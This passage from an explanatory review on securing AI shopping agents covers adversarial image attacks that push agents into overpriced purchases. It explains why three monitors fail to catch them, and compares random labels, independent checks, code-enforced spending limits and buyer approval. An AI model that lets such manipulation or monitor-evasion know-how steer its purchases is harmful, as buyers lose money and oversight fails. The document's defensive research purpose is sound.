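Some defences monitor the agent for signs of an attack. Han and colleagues tested three of them against WebMirage, which succeeded 91.9% of the time without a defence:

- WebSentinel looks for hidden instructions in the page's text. The attack still succeeded 86.5% of the time.
- A consistency check has a separate model describe each picture and compares the description with the agent's interpretation. The rate was 90.5%.
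- WebGuard judges whether the proposed action is risky. It had no effect.

WebMirage doesn't have to produce the signs these monitors check for. It adds no text to the page, doesn't need to change how the agent describes a product, and leads to a purchase click that looks like any other.

Han and colleagues also designed a defence specifically for WebMirage, which replaces the labels of page elements with random six-character codes at every step. A perturbation that pushes the model towards a short label such as "A" then has no fixed target. In retail tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy on unaltered pages also fell, from 100% to 15.9%, evidently because the models were almost unable to write the right code for any product. With LLaVA-1.5, the attack succeeded slightly more often (11.8%) than the agent completed a clean task (10.8%). Much of the apparent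 protection therefore comes from impairing the agent, although training models to use random codes might restore their accuracy.

#### When should the agent ask?

Shimizu and colleagues studied purchases from the buyer's side. They gave sixteen models text descriptions of products, with labelled fields for the price, the return policy and how well the product matched the user's taste. They changed one field at a time to see when a model would stop or ask.

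When the price was 20% above the user's stated limit, the models went ahead with the purchase in only 0.4% of cases. Even models that always bought below the limit stopped above it. PriceBlind, by contrast, succeeded under a strict limit. The tests use different models, but the contrast suggests that agents generally respect a limit when they receive the price as a clearly labelled fact. Adding the result of an independent price check to the agent's input could therefore also help, though the page-code results show that this is less reliable than blocking the click.

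When the instructions gave the agent a lot of freedom, price had little effect on whether it bought, as long as the price was below the limit. The models bought in 91% to 99% of cases, whether the price was 12% or 90% of the limit. A seller who pushes a more expensive product that still fits the budget would be unlikely to make the agent more cautious.

Shimizu and colleagues also added a second, cheaper model that reads the product information before each purchase. If the information doesn't settle the user's known concern, such as whether a shoe is wide enough, the agent has to ask first. For all sixteen models, this stopped every test purchase designed to lack that information. The agents' own assessments of the same information would have caught only 60% of them. With the most permissive instructions, the check led to 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agents had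 always asked.

The result favours an independent check over the agent's own account, but the test was fairly easy because the researchers had removed the missing information themselves, which gave the second model clear cases to find. The second model also checks only whether there is enough information, so a page that fully describes a $499 espresso machine would pass even if the agent used that information badly.

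The most general safeguard is to have the buyer approve each order, but frequent requests are a burden and people may stop reading them. People also disagree about when an agent should ask for approval. Fifteen annotators judged how much they would let an agent do, and even for a well-matched, returnable product at a normal price, 37 of 63 judgements ruled out an automatic purchase. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own judgements predicted, with a median accuracy of 79%, whether that person would allow an automatic purchase.

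Asking the buyer to approve a purchase helps against an altered picture only if the request shows the item and total as the shop recorded them. If it repeats the agent's description instead, the buyer might approve "the basic model, $39" while the basket holds the $499 machine. The Seoul team found a confirmation in Claude for Chrome that didn't identify the item at all, which left the buyer with nothing to check.

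### Which defences depend on the mechanism

Random labels help only if the attack works by making the model write a particular label. Hardening the encoder helps only if the damage comes through the picture's embedding, and compression helps only if it destroys the perturbation. An engineer who doesn't know how the attack works can only guess which defence to choose, and a seller who learns of the choice can adapt to it.

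Purification requires less knowledge of the attack. The defender has to assume that the attack comes through the pixels, but doesn't need to know which picture the seller altered or what error the alteration causes. Because purification only changes images, it would do nothing against a fake review.

A spending limit that ordinary code applies to the checkout total works without anyone knowing why the model erred. A $50 limit stops the $499 order whether the model misread the price, ignored it, gave it too little weight or took it from another listing. Asking the buyer to approve the order works the same way if the request shows the shop's own record of the order.

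These checks can't replace an explanation when the order has no rule that code can apply and the buyer has no time to compare products. With a request such as "get me the best deal", the buyer relies on the agent's judgement, and making that judgement reliable again requires finding out how the altered picture affected it.
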